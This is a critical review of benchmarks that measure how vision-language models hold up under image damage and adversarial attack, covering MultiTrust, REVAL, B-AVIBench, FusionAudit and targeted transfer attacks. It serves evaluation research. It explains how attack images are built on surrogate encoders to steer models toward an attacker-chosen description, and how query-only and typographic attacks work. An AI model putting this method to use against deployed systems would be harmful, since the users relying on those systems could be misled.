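All three benchmarks tested models from 2024 or earlier, so their rankings are of little use for choosing a model in late 2026. The design is still current, though. *Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) presents MultiTrust-X, a successor to MultiTrust that keeps the same five qualities and again groups natural and adversarial changes together under robustness.

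### What each benchmark calls robustness

VHELM defines robustness as still giving the desired answer when the question contains typing errors. Two of its tests add such errors to existing questions. Two others, Unicorn and Bingo, go beyond this definition. Unicorn has sketches and pictures with unusual content, and Bingo has counterfactual pictures and leading questions, such as one that asserts that two squares have the same colour. No test blurs an image or adds a perturbation to it.

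The paper reports a 100% win rate in robustness for the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which would mean that it beat every other model on every robustness test. This cannot be true of all four tests, because GPT-4o scored 81.5% on Unicorn and nine of the other 21 models scored higher, up to 88.6%. The paper's introduction also lists robustness among GPT-4o's weaker areas. The perfect rate probably comes from the typing-error tests alone.

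MultiTrust splits robustness into two halves. The first covers unusual inputs: artistic pictures, images from sensors such as MRI and infrared cameras, and sentences in odd styles. The second covers attacks, and it is the only part of the three benchmarks that measures whether an attacker gets a chosen output from an altered image. The researchers took 100 photographs and prepared two adversarial versions of each on six open image encoders, with a budget of 16/255 and 50 steps. For the untargeted version $x^{adv}$ of an image $x$, they pushed the encoders' features as far as possible from the original ones:

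$$\max_{x^{adv}}\sum_{i=1}^{6}\lVert f_i(x^{adv})-f_i(x)\rVert_2^2$$

Here $f_i$ is the $i$-th encoder. For the targeted version, they chose an object that was not in the picture, such as a parrot, and altered the image to bring its features closer to those of the word for that object. Each of the 21 models then described both versions, and GPT-4 judged whether each description mentioned the true object or the chosen one.

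The untargeted images lowered accuracy by 78.5 points on average. InternVL-Chat (48% correct) and CogVLM (43%) were the most accurate on them, followed by GPT-4V (31%). With the targeted images, more than half the models named the attacker's object over 50% of the time. The targeted attack succeeded least often against Claude 3 (26%), GPT-4V (27%), CogVLM (28%) and InternVL-Chat (34%). With 100 images, each of these rates has a standard error of more than four points, so the order of the first three could be due to chance. GPT-4V's descriptions also mentioned noise or poor quality in 64% of the targeted images, which would warn a user even when the description is wrong.

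Zhang and colleagues attribute the advantage of InternVL-Chat and CogVLM to their image encoders, which differ greatly from the six surrogates. They add that this advantage might disappear if an attacker included those encoders among the surrogates. Ten of the 21 models use a large CLIP encoder of the kind used to prepare the attack. The test therefore largely measures how much a model's encoder differs from the surrogates.

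The score for this half also includes a text test. With $A_u$ the accuracy under the untargeted attack, $S_t$ the success rate of the targeted attack and $A_{text}$ the accuracy on sentences altered to mislead language models, it is

$$\text{Score}_{adv}=100\times\frac{A_u+(1-S_t)+A_{text}}{3}$$

A model would score 30 if it described 10% of the untargeted images correctly, named the attacker's object in 80% of the targeted ones and got 60% of the text tasks right. Two thirds of that score would come from the text tasks. Most of the text tasks are yes-or-no questions, and a model that guesses gets about half of those right.

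### REVAL's one set of attack images

REVAL takes its perception and robustness questions from a single dataset, Dysca, which has clean, damaged, adversarial and "typographic" versions of each picture, the last with misleading words written into it. Because the versions show the same subject, the drop from the clean score isolates the effect of the change much better than comparing two unrelated tests would.

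Zhang and colleagues report that ordinary image damage changed scores by less than one point in this test, and they conclude that the models are strongly robust to corruption. Some alterations in VLM-RobustBench lower scores far more, so the REVAL result may reflect mild damage. Misleading words did much more harm in REVAL, where GPT-4o lost 19 points and GLM-4V-9B, the best model on clean pictures, lost 30.

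For the adversarial version, the researchers ran projected gradient descent on one model, InstructBLIP-Flan-T5-XL, and tested all the others on the resulting images. The attack aims at the image encoder, and twelve of the 26 models use the same one. Eleven of those twelve scored between 30 and 35 on the attacked images, down from between 40 and 71 on clean ones. The twelfth, MiniGPT-v2, lost less than two points, and the paper does not explain why. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and eleven models with other encoders lost only 1.4 to 3.5 points.

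Three pairs of models have adversarial scores that are identical to two decimals. This is very unlikely with 28,217 questions, so the column may contain copying errors, but the overall pattern is too strong for that to matter.

The same models can score very differently depending on the surrogate used to prepare the attack. The two versions of LLaVA-1.5 lost about two points under REVAL's attack, which was prepared on an encoder they do not use. In MultiTrust, where the surrogates included a close match for their encoder, no LLaVA model correctly described more than 21% of the images altered by untargeted attacks. The tasks also differ, with REVAL using question answering and MultiTrust using image description, but the match between encoders is the most likely reason for so large a gap.

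### How many scores become one

The simplest summary is the plain average. If model $i$ scores $s_{i,t}$ on test $t$ and there are $T$ tests, its average is $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t s_{i,t}$. The tests have to share a scale first. Benchmarks usually put each score on a scale from 0 to 100 with

$$s'=100\times\frac{s-L}{U-L}$$

where $L$ and $U$ are the lowest and highest possible values. A grade of 3 on a scale from 1 to 5 becomes 50, and an attack success rate of 80% becomes a resistance of 20.

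The choice of $L$ can change the result. When Zhang and colleagues compare question formats in REVAL, they set $L$ to the score that guessing would give, which is 50% for true-or-false questions and 25% for questions with four options. An accuracy of 60% then becomes 20 on true-or-false questions and 47 on four-option questions. Without this correction, guessing on true-or-false questions would add about 50 points to a model's sum.

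Mean win rate avoids a common scale by counting victories. In VHELM, a model's win rate on a test is the probability that it beats another model picked at random. With $M$ models, the mean over all tests is

$$W_i=\frac{1}{T(M-1)}\sum_{t}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbf{1}[s_{i,t}>s_{j,t}]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

The next table compares the methods on three invented models, P, Q and R. The last test is a targeted attack, scored by the share of attempts that fail.

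| Invented model | Typing errors | Blur | Unusual images | Attack resisted | Average | Lowest score | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90 | 88 | 80 | 10 | 67.0 | 10 | 0.625 |
| Q | 70 | 70 | 82 | 40 | 65.5 | 40 | 0.500 |
| R | 75 | 60 | 60 | 50 | 61.3 | 50 | 0.375 |

Model P ranks first by average and by win rate because its good results on typing errors and blur offset its weakness to targeted attacks, in which an attacker gets it to produce a chosen output nine times in ten. Ranking by each model's lowest score reverses the order.

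Suppose a fourth model, S, scores 60, 55, 81 and 20. S loses to Q on every test but beats P on unusual images and on the attack. Q now wins 8 of its 12 comparisons and P wins 7, so Q leads by 0.667 to 0.583. P and Q have not changed, and their average scores are the same, but a reader who saw only the two leaderboards might conclude that Q had improved.

Win rates from two releases of a leaderboard are therefore not comparable if the releases include different models. Including several similar models also gives some results extra weight. VHELM has five versions of Gemini 1.5, and a model that beats one of them on a test will often beat the rest, so a single advantage can count five times. Win rates also don't reflect the margin of each win. On Unicorn, GPT-4o's 81.5% beats GPT-4 Turbo's 81.1%, and this counts as much as a 50-point lead, even though each score has a sampling error of over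 one point.

InternLM-XComposer-VL-7B is a published case that resembles model P. In REVAL, it scores 72.1 on damaged pictures and 30.3 on adversarial ones, the lowest adversarial result in the benchmark. It still ranks tenth of 26 overall, because losing 41 points on one of eleven topics lowers the average by only 3.7 points.

### Robustness and general ability

More capable models tend to do better on broad benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues compared MultiTrust's overall ranking, which combines all five qualities, with results on two general tests, MMBench and MME, and found a correlation of 0.60 across their 21 models. Most pairs of qualities were not significantly correlated with each other. The exceptions, such as truthfulness and privacy awareness, require similar recognition skills.

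Calculated from REVAL's published scores for 25 of its 26 models, the rank correlation between perception on clean pictures and accuracy on damaged ones is 0.99. The correlation between clean perception and accuracy on adversarial pictures is about 0.63, but this figure combines two groups of models. The attack hardly affected 14 models, so their adversarial scores are close to their clean scores and the correlation is again 0.99. The other 11 models all scored within about four points of one another under attack, regardless of ability. Neither group's results indicate how a model would perform against an attack prepared on its own encoder.

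Ren and colleagues made the general form of this argument in 2024. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting a gain in capability as progress in safety, and argue that benchmarks which track capability make this easy. A developer can train a larger model, get a higher safety score and claim that the product is safer.

To test how common the problem is, they gathered chat models' results on twelve capability benchmarks, put the scores on the same scale and extracted the first principal component. This is the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models, and it accounted for 71% of the variation. About half of the safety benchmarks had a high rank correlation with this capability score. For image classifiers, they used ImageNet accuracy as the capability score.

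On adversarial robustness the results split sharply:

| Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| ImageNet-A: natural photographs that are hard to classify | 0.98 |
| ANLI: sentences that people wrote to fool older models | 0.82 |
| AdvGLUE: text altered to fool older models | 0.66 |
| AdvGLUE++: the same with stronger attacks | 0.46 |
| Three sets of jailbreak prompts | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Projected gradient descent on ImageNet, budget 8/255 | −0.42 |

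The tests in the upper rows are fixed sets of hard items, which newer models increasingly get right. Scores on the unaltered tasks behind AdvGLUE correlate with capability at 0.62, about as strongly as scores on the altered ones, so the alterations did little to make the benchmark measure something other than capability. MultiTrust's adversarial score takes its text tasks from AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++, so a third of that score probably reflects general language ability.

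The figure of −0.42 for gradient attacks comes from 63 classifiers that had all undergone adversarial training. Such training often lowers accuracy on clean images, so classifiers with more of it would be both more robust and less accurate. The result shows that robustness and accuracy don't always rise together, but not that making an ordinary vision-language model more capable would make it easier to attack.

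### Replies to the argument

Researchers can control for capability, for instance by comparing defences on a single fixed model, but Ren and colleagues argue that such norms tend not to last. They cite corruption robustness, where early work proposed measures such as relative mCE and later work gradually returned to measures that reward accuracy. They prefer benchmarks designed from the start to remove the influence of capability.

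If more capable models read damaged pictures better, a buyer who wants good answers from damaged pictures can rely on a score that correlates with capability. The correlation is a problem for a developer who claims credit for safety work, or for anyone who takes the score as evidence about a different kind of attack. Ren and colleagues warn that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good. A test that produced random numbers would have a correlation of about zero.

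*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that safety tests involve a judgement about harm as well as a measurement of skill. GPT-5 might rate as less safe than GPT-2 because it can help with weapons in ways GPT-2 never could. Scores on tests of that kind can therefore be expected to correlate negatively with capability. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes early evidence from benchmarks of tool-using AI systems that more capable models are more vulnerable to attack.

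Correlations based on few models can be unreliable. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) reran four safety benchmarks for such agents on up to 22 language models. Two of the benchmarks had a rank correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but +0.02 across 18. When the researchers repeatedly drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other. MultiTrust's correlation of 0.60 is more reliable because it covers 21 models, but many of them are closely related, including six from the LLaVA family.

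The choice of metric also affects the results. One of the four benchmarks, R-Judge, asks a model to sort records of an agent's behaviour into safe and unsafe. Wang and colleagues found that R-Judge scores had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, when they gave both kinds of record equal weight, and 0.16 when they scored only the safe ones. The benchmark's official metric is even worse, because a program that always answers "unsafe" outscores five of 21 real models.

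In the same study, Wang and colleagues did find two safety tests whose scores were correlated, even after adjusting for general knowledge. Across 19 models, the correlation between AgentHarm, which measures whether an agent carries out harmful tasks, and a separate jailbreak test was 0.72, with a wide uncertainty interval of 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests, so one test's score may well predict another's when they test for the same behavior.

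### What broad scores are good for

Before VHELM, many of these models had no published results on most of its nine qualities. VHELM surveyed earlier papers, technical reports and launch posts and found that developers had mainly reported perception, knowledge and reasoning. Only about five of the 22 models had robustness results. A broad benchmark fills such gaps and may reveal problems with qualities that a user wasn't worried about.

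VHELM also makes results comparable by giving every model the same prompts and settings. These differ between separate papers, and small changes in them can noticeably alter a model's score. VHELM publishes the raw answers too, so others can check them. But applying the same rules to every model penalized several open models, which wrote long sentences when told to reply with a single letter and lost points under exact matching. Part of the gap between open and closed models therefore reflects how well they follow formatting instructions.

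*Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) reports interviews with developers of safety benchmarks, who named similar purposes: measuring progress, comparing models and holding companies to account. Many did not know whether anyone used their benchmarks for these purposes, and some doubted that published safety scores meant much.

Broad tests are most convincing when they find a gross weakness. Words written into pictures lowered GLM-4V-9B's score by 30 points, which is far too much to be noise, and a buyer who looked only at its clean score, the highest of the 26 models, would have had no warning. An attack that works with images prepared on other models also proves that a weakness exists. A good result is much weaker evidence of resistance. REVAL's adversarial images lowered GPT-4o's score by only about two points, but the researchers had prepared them on the encoder of a small open model and never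 adapted them to GPT-4o.

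## Fourteen models under four kinds of test: B-AVIBench

MultiTrust and REVAL prepared their adversarial images on a few open encoders and showed every model the same pictures. B-AVIBench instead runs a separate attack against each model, and it tests the same models on ordinary image damage, altered wording and loaded questions. It is therefore the most direct evidence on whether models that cope with bad pictures also cope with an attacker. Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *B-AVIBench*, tested 14 open models, and a journal version of *B-AVIBench* (2025) followed. (They are a different team from those behind MultiTrust and REVAL.)

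Thirteen of the 14 models date from 2023 and the last, Moe-LLaVA, from January 2024. Their scores are of no use for choosing a model today, and the attack is untargeted. The design is still valuable because it applies four kinds of test to the same models, so the scores show directly whether the rankings agree.

### From 2,550 questions to 316,000 test items

The questions come mostly from Tiny LVLM-eHub, an earlier test of general ability. They cover ten tasks in five groups: visual perception (450 questions), extracting knowledge such as printed text from a picture (950), reasoning (750), common sense (250), and object hallucination, or describing things that are not in the picture (150). Zhang and colleagues turned these questions and a new set about bias into four kinds of test.

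| Test | Items | What changes | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image damage | 145,350 | 19 corruptions at three severities | 1 − average share of the score lost |
| Optimised image attack | about 26,700 | noise fitted to each model and picture | 1 − attack success rate |
| Text attack | 89,100 | ten ways of altering the instruction | 1 − average share of the score lost |
| Content bias | 55,000 | new pictures with yes-or-no questions | accuracy |

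The first version of the paper, *AVIBench* (2024), had 260,000 items. Nearly all the growth since then has been in text attacks, which numbered 33,000 in that version.

For image damage and text attacks, the benchmark computes an average score drop rate. With $b_m$ the score before the change and $a_m$ the score after it,

$$\text{ASDR}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{b_m-a_m}{b_m}\qquad\qquad \text{robustness}=1-\text{ASDR}$$

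A model that falls from 60 to 54 and one that falls from 20 to 18 both lose a tenth of their score, so both get 0.90. The paper defines the sum over single questions, but the formula would then divide by zero for any question the model originally got wrong, so the researchers presumably applied it to the scores of whole tasks.

The text attacks include misspellings, replaced words, sentence-level changes and rephrasings. They change only the part of the instruction that many questions share, such as "Choose the best answer from the following choices". The most harmful method, TextFooler, replaces words and reduced the models' scores by 67% on average, while rewording that imitates speakers of other languages reduced them by 4%.

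### An attack that sees only the replies

The optimised attacks are decision-based, meaning the attacker can query the model but sees only its final answer, not its probabilities. B-AVIBench allows up to 1,500 queries per picture. The attack first adds Gaussian noise (random grain), making it stronger with each query until the model's answer scores zero. If 100 queries don't achieve this, the attack fails. If they do, the result is a successful but very noisy adversarial image, and the attack uses the remaining queries to reduce the noise. A method called PAR removes noise patch by patch wherever the answer stays wrong without it. Then either Boundary or SurFree searches for an image closer to the original for which the model's answer still scores zero.

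Zhang and colleagues measure the change as the Euclidean distance between the two images at 224 by 224 pixels. The cleaning reduces the average distance from about 25 after PAR to 10 with Boundary and 3 with SurFree. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as these distances suggest, changing every value by 8/255 would give a distance of 12.

"Success" here means a task score of zero, so any wrong answer counts. B-AVIBench doesn't test whether an attack can make a model produce a chosen text, though attacks with query-only access can also aim for that. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (2026) describes one that places a patch on the picture to make the model produce a text such as "I am sorry".

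The attack suits closed models, but Zhang and colleagues did not run it on any. Citing restricted access, they tested GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision only on the bias questions. At 1,500 queries for each of 2,550 questions, a full run could take 3.8 million queries per model.

### First under damage, last under attack

MiniGPT-4 ties for first place under image damage with a score of 0.93, and OpenFlamingo-V2 is close behind with 0.91. Under the optimised attack, OpenFlamingo-V2 still scores 0.86, but MiniGPT-4 comes last with 0.09.

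The table lists all 14 models. The numbers in brackets are ranks, and $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks. Tied models share the average of their places.

| Model | Image damage | Optimised attack | $d^2$ | Text attack | Content bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.93 (1.5) | 0.09 (14) | 156.25 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Otter | 0.93 (1.5) | 0.34 (12) | 110.25 | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.91 (3.5) | 0.53 (7) | 12.25 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
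| OpenFlamingo-V2 | 0.91 (3.5) | 0.86 (1) | 6.25 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| PandaGPT | 0.90 (5) | 0.57 (6) | 1 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| InternLM-XComposer | 0.89 (6) | 0.61 (3) | 9 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.88 (7.5) | 0.49 (8) | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Moe-LLaVA | 0.88 (7.5) | 0.72 (2) | 30.25 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| LLaVA | 0.87 (9) | 0.37 (11) | 4 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.86 (11) | 0.58 (5) | 36 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
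| VPGTrans | 0.86 (11) | 0.42 (10) | 1 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| LLaMA-Adapter V2 | 0.86 (11) | 0.47 (9) | 4 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| ShareGPT4V | 0.85 (13) | 0.59 (4) | 81 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 0.83 (14) | 0.19 (13) | 1 | 0.64 | 0.58 |

The squared differences add up to 452.5, so the rank correlation between image damage and the optimised attack is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\times452.5}{14\times(14^2-1)}=1-\frac{2715}{2730}\approx0.005$$

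The tie-corrected formula gives −0.002. Either way, the two orders are unrelated in this sample. With only fourteen models, though, the estimate is imprecise. An approximate 95% interval comes from converting $\rho$ to $z=\operatorname{artanh}(\rho)$, adding and subtracting $1.96/\sqrt{n-3}$, and converting back. For a correlation of zero and $n=14$, it runs from −0.53 to 0.53, which includes moderately strong correlations in both directions.

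The same calculation for every pair of tests gives the following, with intervals in brackets.

| | Optimised attack | Text attack | Content bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image damage | 0.00 (−0.53 to 0.53) | −0.58 (−0.85 to −0.08) | −0.32 (−0.73 to 0.25) |
| Optimised attack | | −0.24 (−0.69 to 0.33) | 0.59 (0.08 to 0.85) |
| Text attack | | | 0.17 (−0.40 to 0.64) |

Three of the six correlations are negative. If all four tests measured a single "general robustness", all six would be positive. But only two of the intervals exclude zero, both narrowly. With six independent comparisons, there is about a one in four chance that at least one interval would exclude zero even if no two tests were related.

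### How much rests on a few models

The zero correlation between image damage and the optimised attack depends on two weak early models, MiniGPT-4 and Otter, which contribute 266.5 of the 452.5 sum of squared rank differences. Without them, the correlation rises to 0.50. That figure is also uncertain, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.83. Leaving out mPLUG-Owl as well, which ranks last of the remaining 12 models on both tests, lowers the correlation to 0.35.

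The two models that don't fit show that a model can have a high damage score and very little resistance to this attack. There is no good reason to discard them just because they don't fit, but we can't tell from the data how common such cases are.

Language model size may partly explain the negative correlations with text attacks. The three models with the lowest text scores, BLIP-2, OpenFlamingo-V2 and Moe-LLaVA, are the only ones whose language models have about 2 to 3 billion parameters. All the others have at least 7 billion. The three score between 0.49 and 0.50, and the next model scores 0.59. Small language models may be easier to confuse with garbled instructions, whatever happens to the image. Leaving the three out changes the correlation between the optimised attack and the text attack from −0.24 to 0.27, but the correlation between image damage and text attacks only weakens, from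 −0.58 to −0.50.

Zhang and colleagues looked for other causes, such as the number of parameters trained to connect the encoder to the language model. They report that models with fewer trained parameters resist image damage better. But the lowest data point, at 3.1 million parameters, comes from MiniGPT-4 alone, and several others also come from single models. The researchers acknowledge that the models differ in too many ways for a controlled comparison.

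They also compared each robustness score with the models' average score before any attack. The Pearson correlation was 0.51 for the optimised attack and 0.42 for content bias, and weaker for image damage and text attacks. Squared, the first two correlations mean that the pre-attack score accounts for 26% and 18% of the variation. Zhang and colleagues suggest that ability may help predict resistance to these two tests, but they call the explained share low. With only 14 models, both confidence intervals include zero. If the relationship is real, it could also explain part of the 0.59 correlation between the two tests.

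### What the attack score really counts

Zhang and colleagues point out that all three attack methods have identical success rates because they begin with the same noise. The random noise, which grows over the first 100 queries, apparently determines whether an attack succeeds, and the optimisation afterwards only makes the change smaller. The robustness score uses only the success rate, so a score of 0.09 for MiniGPT-4 means that random noise, at some strength, reduced the scores of 91% of its answers to zero.

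The image-damage test also includes Gaussian noise, and the two scores differ largely because they are calculated differently. The damage score averages the loss over fixed settings, while the attack score allows up to 100 attempts with noise on each picture and records a failure if any attempt works. Suppose a model answered 7% of queries wrongly, at random and independently. Its average loss would be about 7%, for a damage score of 0.93. The probability of at least one failure in 33 queries would be $1-0.93^{33}$, or 91%, for an attack score of 0.09. These scores match MiniGPT-4's only because of the numbers chosen, and real failures are not independent, but the example shows that an unstable model could produce both scores without being especially vulnerable to a clever attacker.

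The measured distances support this reading. On both perception and hallucination questions, the attack on MiniGPT-4 succeeded every time, and the average distance after SurFree was 0.00. A change that rounds to zero hardly counts as an attack, so either MiniGPT-4 was already wrong about the original picture, or its answers varied so much that repeating the question was enough to get a wrong one.

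Models that share an image encoder also get very different scores. MiniGPT-4, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP all use the same frozen encoder, so an equally noisy picture gives all three the same features, but they score 0.09, 0.53 and 0.49. Four models that share a frozen CLIP encoder range from 0.34 to 0.86. In REVAL, by contrast, nearly all the models with a common encoder scored about the same under an attack aimed at that encoder. B-AVIBench's attack score mostly reflects what happens after the encoder, including how a model words its answers and how the benchmark marks them.

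Distance would be a fairer measure of the optimised part, because a robust model should force the attacker to make a larger change. OpenFlamingo-V2 has the best success-rate score of the 14 models, but the attacks that succeeded against it needed an average distance of only 2.27, which ties for second smallest. PandaGPT (4.63) and ShareGPT4V (4.37) are among the models that required the largest distances. Distance is also flawed, because it covers only the attacks that worked, and those are a different set of pictures for each model. The rank correlation between image damage and distance is −0.04, so the lack of a relation holds for both success rate and distance.

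### Narrow ranges, weak models and a missing task

All 14 damage scores lie between 0.83 and 0.93, while the attack scores range from 0.09 to 0.86. Frost, saturation, fog and brightness, four of the 19 corruptions, each lower performance by 2% or less. Because the damage scores are so close, small errors move models several places in the ranking. Adding 0.02 to LLaVA-1.5's score would move it from a three-way tie for tenth to a tie for seventh. This noise in the ranks pulls any correlation towards zero, so any real relation between damage and attack scores could be stronger than the table suggests.

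The scores are harder to interpret for weak models. B-AVIBench defines the attack success rate as "the proportion of successful attacks", which doesn't specify how to count questions that a model already gets wrong on the original picture. A weak model looks fragile if these count as successful attacks and robust if they count as failed ones. The damage score rewards guessing, as scores on MMMU-Pro can, because a model that guesses on yes-or-no questions does no worse after damage and so gets a perfect 1.

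Recent work still runs into such floors. In *BRUCE*, Claude Opus 4.7 scored zero on undamaged pictures in one set of multiple-choice chemistry questions, so damage could not lower its score. The paper attributes the zero to difficulty, but guessing normally gets some multiple-choice questions right, so the answer format may be the cause. One remedy is to analyse the questions a model initially got right separately from those it initially got wrong, as *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) does in a revised account of Bench-C.

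OpenFlamingo-V2 may be so hard to attack because it seems to say "yes" to almost everything, and noise can't change an answer that doesn't depend on the picture. On object hallucination, where tests usually ask whether some object is present, the attack succeeded against it only 1% of the time. On bias questions where the right answer is "yes", its accuracy is 100% or nearly so for whether a picture looks violent, hateful or otherwise unsafe, and 100% for whether it shows a wedding or a funeral. Where the right answer is "no", its accuracy is 9% on questions such as whether a job suits men better, and 4% on similar questions about race. LLaVA's results have the same pattern, so it also seems to say "yes" to almost everything.

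This also undermines the content-bias score. The published averages match a plain mean over 11 categories, seven of which have "yes" as the right answer. A program that always answered "yes" would score 7/11, or 0.64, beating five of the 14 open models and coming within three points of GPT-4V.

The rule that an attack succeeds only at a score of exactly zero produces other odd results. On knowledge questions, attack success rates are between 9% and 13% for six models and between 54% and 93% for the other eight. Robustness is unlikely to divide models so cleanly. Replies to these questions can earn partial credit, for example through an F1 score that counts matching words, so a model that writes longer answers might nearly always score slightly above zero. Perception answers are more often simply right or wrong. Attacks on mPLUG-Owl, for example, succeed 100% of the time on perception questions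 but 13% of the time on knowledge questions.

LLaVA and Moe-LLaVA scored zero on object hallucination before any attack, so B-AVIBench has no attack success rate for them on that ability. It averages LLaVA's other four rates inconsistently. They are 0.60, 0.85, 0.62 and 0.45, with a mean of 0.63, but the detailed results list the average as 0.51, roughly their sum divided by five, as if the missing attack had always failed. The overall ranking gives LLaVA a robustness score of 0.37, which implies the correct 0.63. If the ranking had used the lower average, LLaVA would have tied for eighth place instead of coming eleventh. For Moe-LLaVA, the detailed results and the ranking both average over four abilities.

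Even without this slip, the scores would be averages over different sets of tasks, because those for LLaVA and Moe-LLaVA leave out the hallucination questions. This matters because each ability counts for a fifth of the average, so the 150 hallucination questions weigh as much as the 950 knowledge questions. LLaVA-1.5 and ShareGPT4V fail at least 80% of the time on the hallucination questions. Scoring all 14 models on only the four abilities they share raises LLaVA-1.5 from 0.58 to 0.68. However, the order hardly changes and the correlation with image damage becomes −0.03, so the missing task does not explain the main result.

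### A partial repeat on newer models

The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field's evaluation protocols as fragmented, and no study since B-AVIBench seems to have repeated its comparison on current models. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tests each of its models under both corruption and attack, but most are LLaVA variants with different protective encoders.

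*FusionAudit* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) is the closest match to B-AVIBench in breadth. It tested 18 open models, from BLIP-2 to Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, on the same 1,500 questions about charts, documents and photographs. One attack altered the pixels using full access to each model's weights, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 40 steps. A separate attack wrote a wrong answer into the picture. Each model was scored only on the questions it had answered correctly before the attack. This removes the main distortion in B-AVIBench, but it means that the models were scored on different questions. BLIP-2 got 19.8% right, so its rates are based on about 300 questions, presumably easy ones.

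The rankings again change greatly between tests. Qwen3.5-4B resisted a standard pixel attack best, failing on 31.7% of questions, but ranked fifteenth when the researchers overlaid a wrong answer as text. LLaVA-1.5 ranked last under the pixel attack, failing on 82.0% of questions, but second best against the overlaid text, failing on 8.5%. The rank correlation between the two tests, calculated from the published rates, is 0.01, with an interval of about −0.46 to 0.47.

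Some of this apparent resistance may again come from an inability to read the inserted words, since words a model can't read won't mislead it. The four models with the oldest type of design, including LLaVA-1.5, read out the words 39% of the time on average when asked to, compared with 81% for the seven newest designs. The words usually didn't mislead the newest designs even though they could read them. Among these models, 13.2% of answers became wrong, and 11.6% were wrong and also contained the attacker's text, so most of the failures would also count as successes for a targeted attack.

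Model rankings are much more similar under two attacks of the same kind. *FusionAudit* introduces a stronger pixel attack, MANTIS, which concentrates on the first word or word piece where the right answer and a prepared wrong one differ. The rankings under MANTIS and the standard pixel attack have a rank correlation of 0.68. Clean accuracy correlates almost as closely with results under the standard attack, at 0.66, so general ability could explain much of the similarity.

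Zhang and colleagues also combined all their attacks, counting a question as failed if any attack succeeded on it. The combined ranking had a correlation of 0.84 with the ranking under the standard pixel attack alone, but eight of the 18 models moved three or more places. Gemma3-12B, for example, fell from second to seventh. The correlation is somewhat inflated because the combined measure includes the standard attack's own successes. *FusionAudit* does not test ordinary image damage or query-only attacks, so B-AVIBench's central comparison has yet to be made on models of this generation.

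## Steering a closed model towards a chosen description: targeted transfer attacks

B-AVIBench and *FusionAudit* ran their pixel attacks only on open models and counted any wrong answer as a success. The developers of GPT, Claude and Gemini keep their weights private, so an attacker who wants a chosen description from one of these models usually needs a transfer attack. Several teams tested such targeted attacks on commercial models in 2026. They used much the same photographs, budget and scoring rule, so their results show whether resistance to one targeted attack predicts resistance to another.

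### The 2023 protocol

Zhao and colleagues established the method that later attacks followed. They paired each ImageNet photograph with a random MS-COCO caption, which served as the reply the attacker wanted. An image generator turned the caption into a target picture. The researchers then altered the photograph, within a budget of 8/255, until an open image encoder produced similar features for it and the target picture. They showed the altered photograph to a different model and asked what it contained.

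Later attacks mostly keep this objective and use several surrogate encoders. With $f_m$ the $m$-th encoder, $x$ the photograph, $x^{tar}$ the target picture and $\epsilon$ the budget, the attacker looks for

$$\max_{\lVert x^{adv}-x\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \sum_{m}\operatorname{sim}\big(f_m(x^{adv}),f_m(x^{tar})\big)$$

where sim measures how closely two feature vectors agree. The model under attack appears nowhere in the formula, which is why its similarity to the surrogates matters so much.

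Zhao and colleagues also tried matching the photograph directly to the caption, which is possible because CLIP places images and text in one feature space. This worked better than picture matching on a CLIP surrogate, where similarity to the caption was 0.57 rather than 0.30, but worse on other models, which they put down to overfitting. MultiTrust matched its targeted images to a word, so picture matching might have steered its 21 models more often.

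The researchers scored each reply by using CLIP's text encoders to measure its similarity to the chosen caption. The table gives the average score over five encoders.

| Similarity of reply to chosen caption | Unaltered photograph | Transfer attack | Transfer plus queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| UniDiffuser | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
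| Img2Prompt | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| LLaVA | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.54 |

Unrelated sentences score about 0.4 in similarity, so the transfer attack alone did almost nothing to LLaVA or Img2Prompt. Querying the model and adjusting the image based on its replies helped in every case. But an average similarity doesn't show how often the attacker got the chosen reply. LLaVA's 0.54 could come from a minority of close matches or from a slight shift in every reply.

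### How the 2026 studies count a success

The newer studies start from a target picture instead of a caption, and they report a success rate. The model under attack describes both the altered photograph and the target picture. A judge, usually GPT-4o, rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a rating of 0.5 or more counts as a success.

The judge is instructed to put most weight on the main subject and ignore fine detail. It should give ratings from 0.5 to 0.7 to descriptions that have the same subject but a different perspective or missing details. If the target picture shows a man in a red jacket skiing past a lift, "a skier on a snowy slope" would probably pass. An attack therefore succeeds if the model reports roughly the attacker's subject, even if it doesn't produce a sentence the attacker wrote.

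### Eight attacks on commercial models

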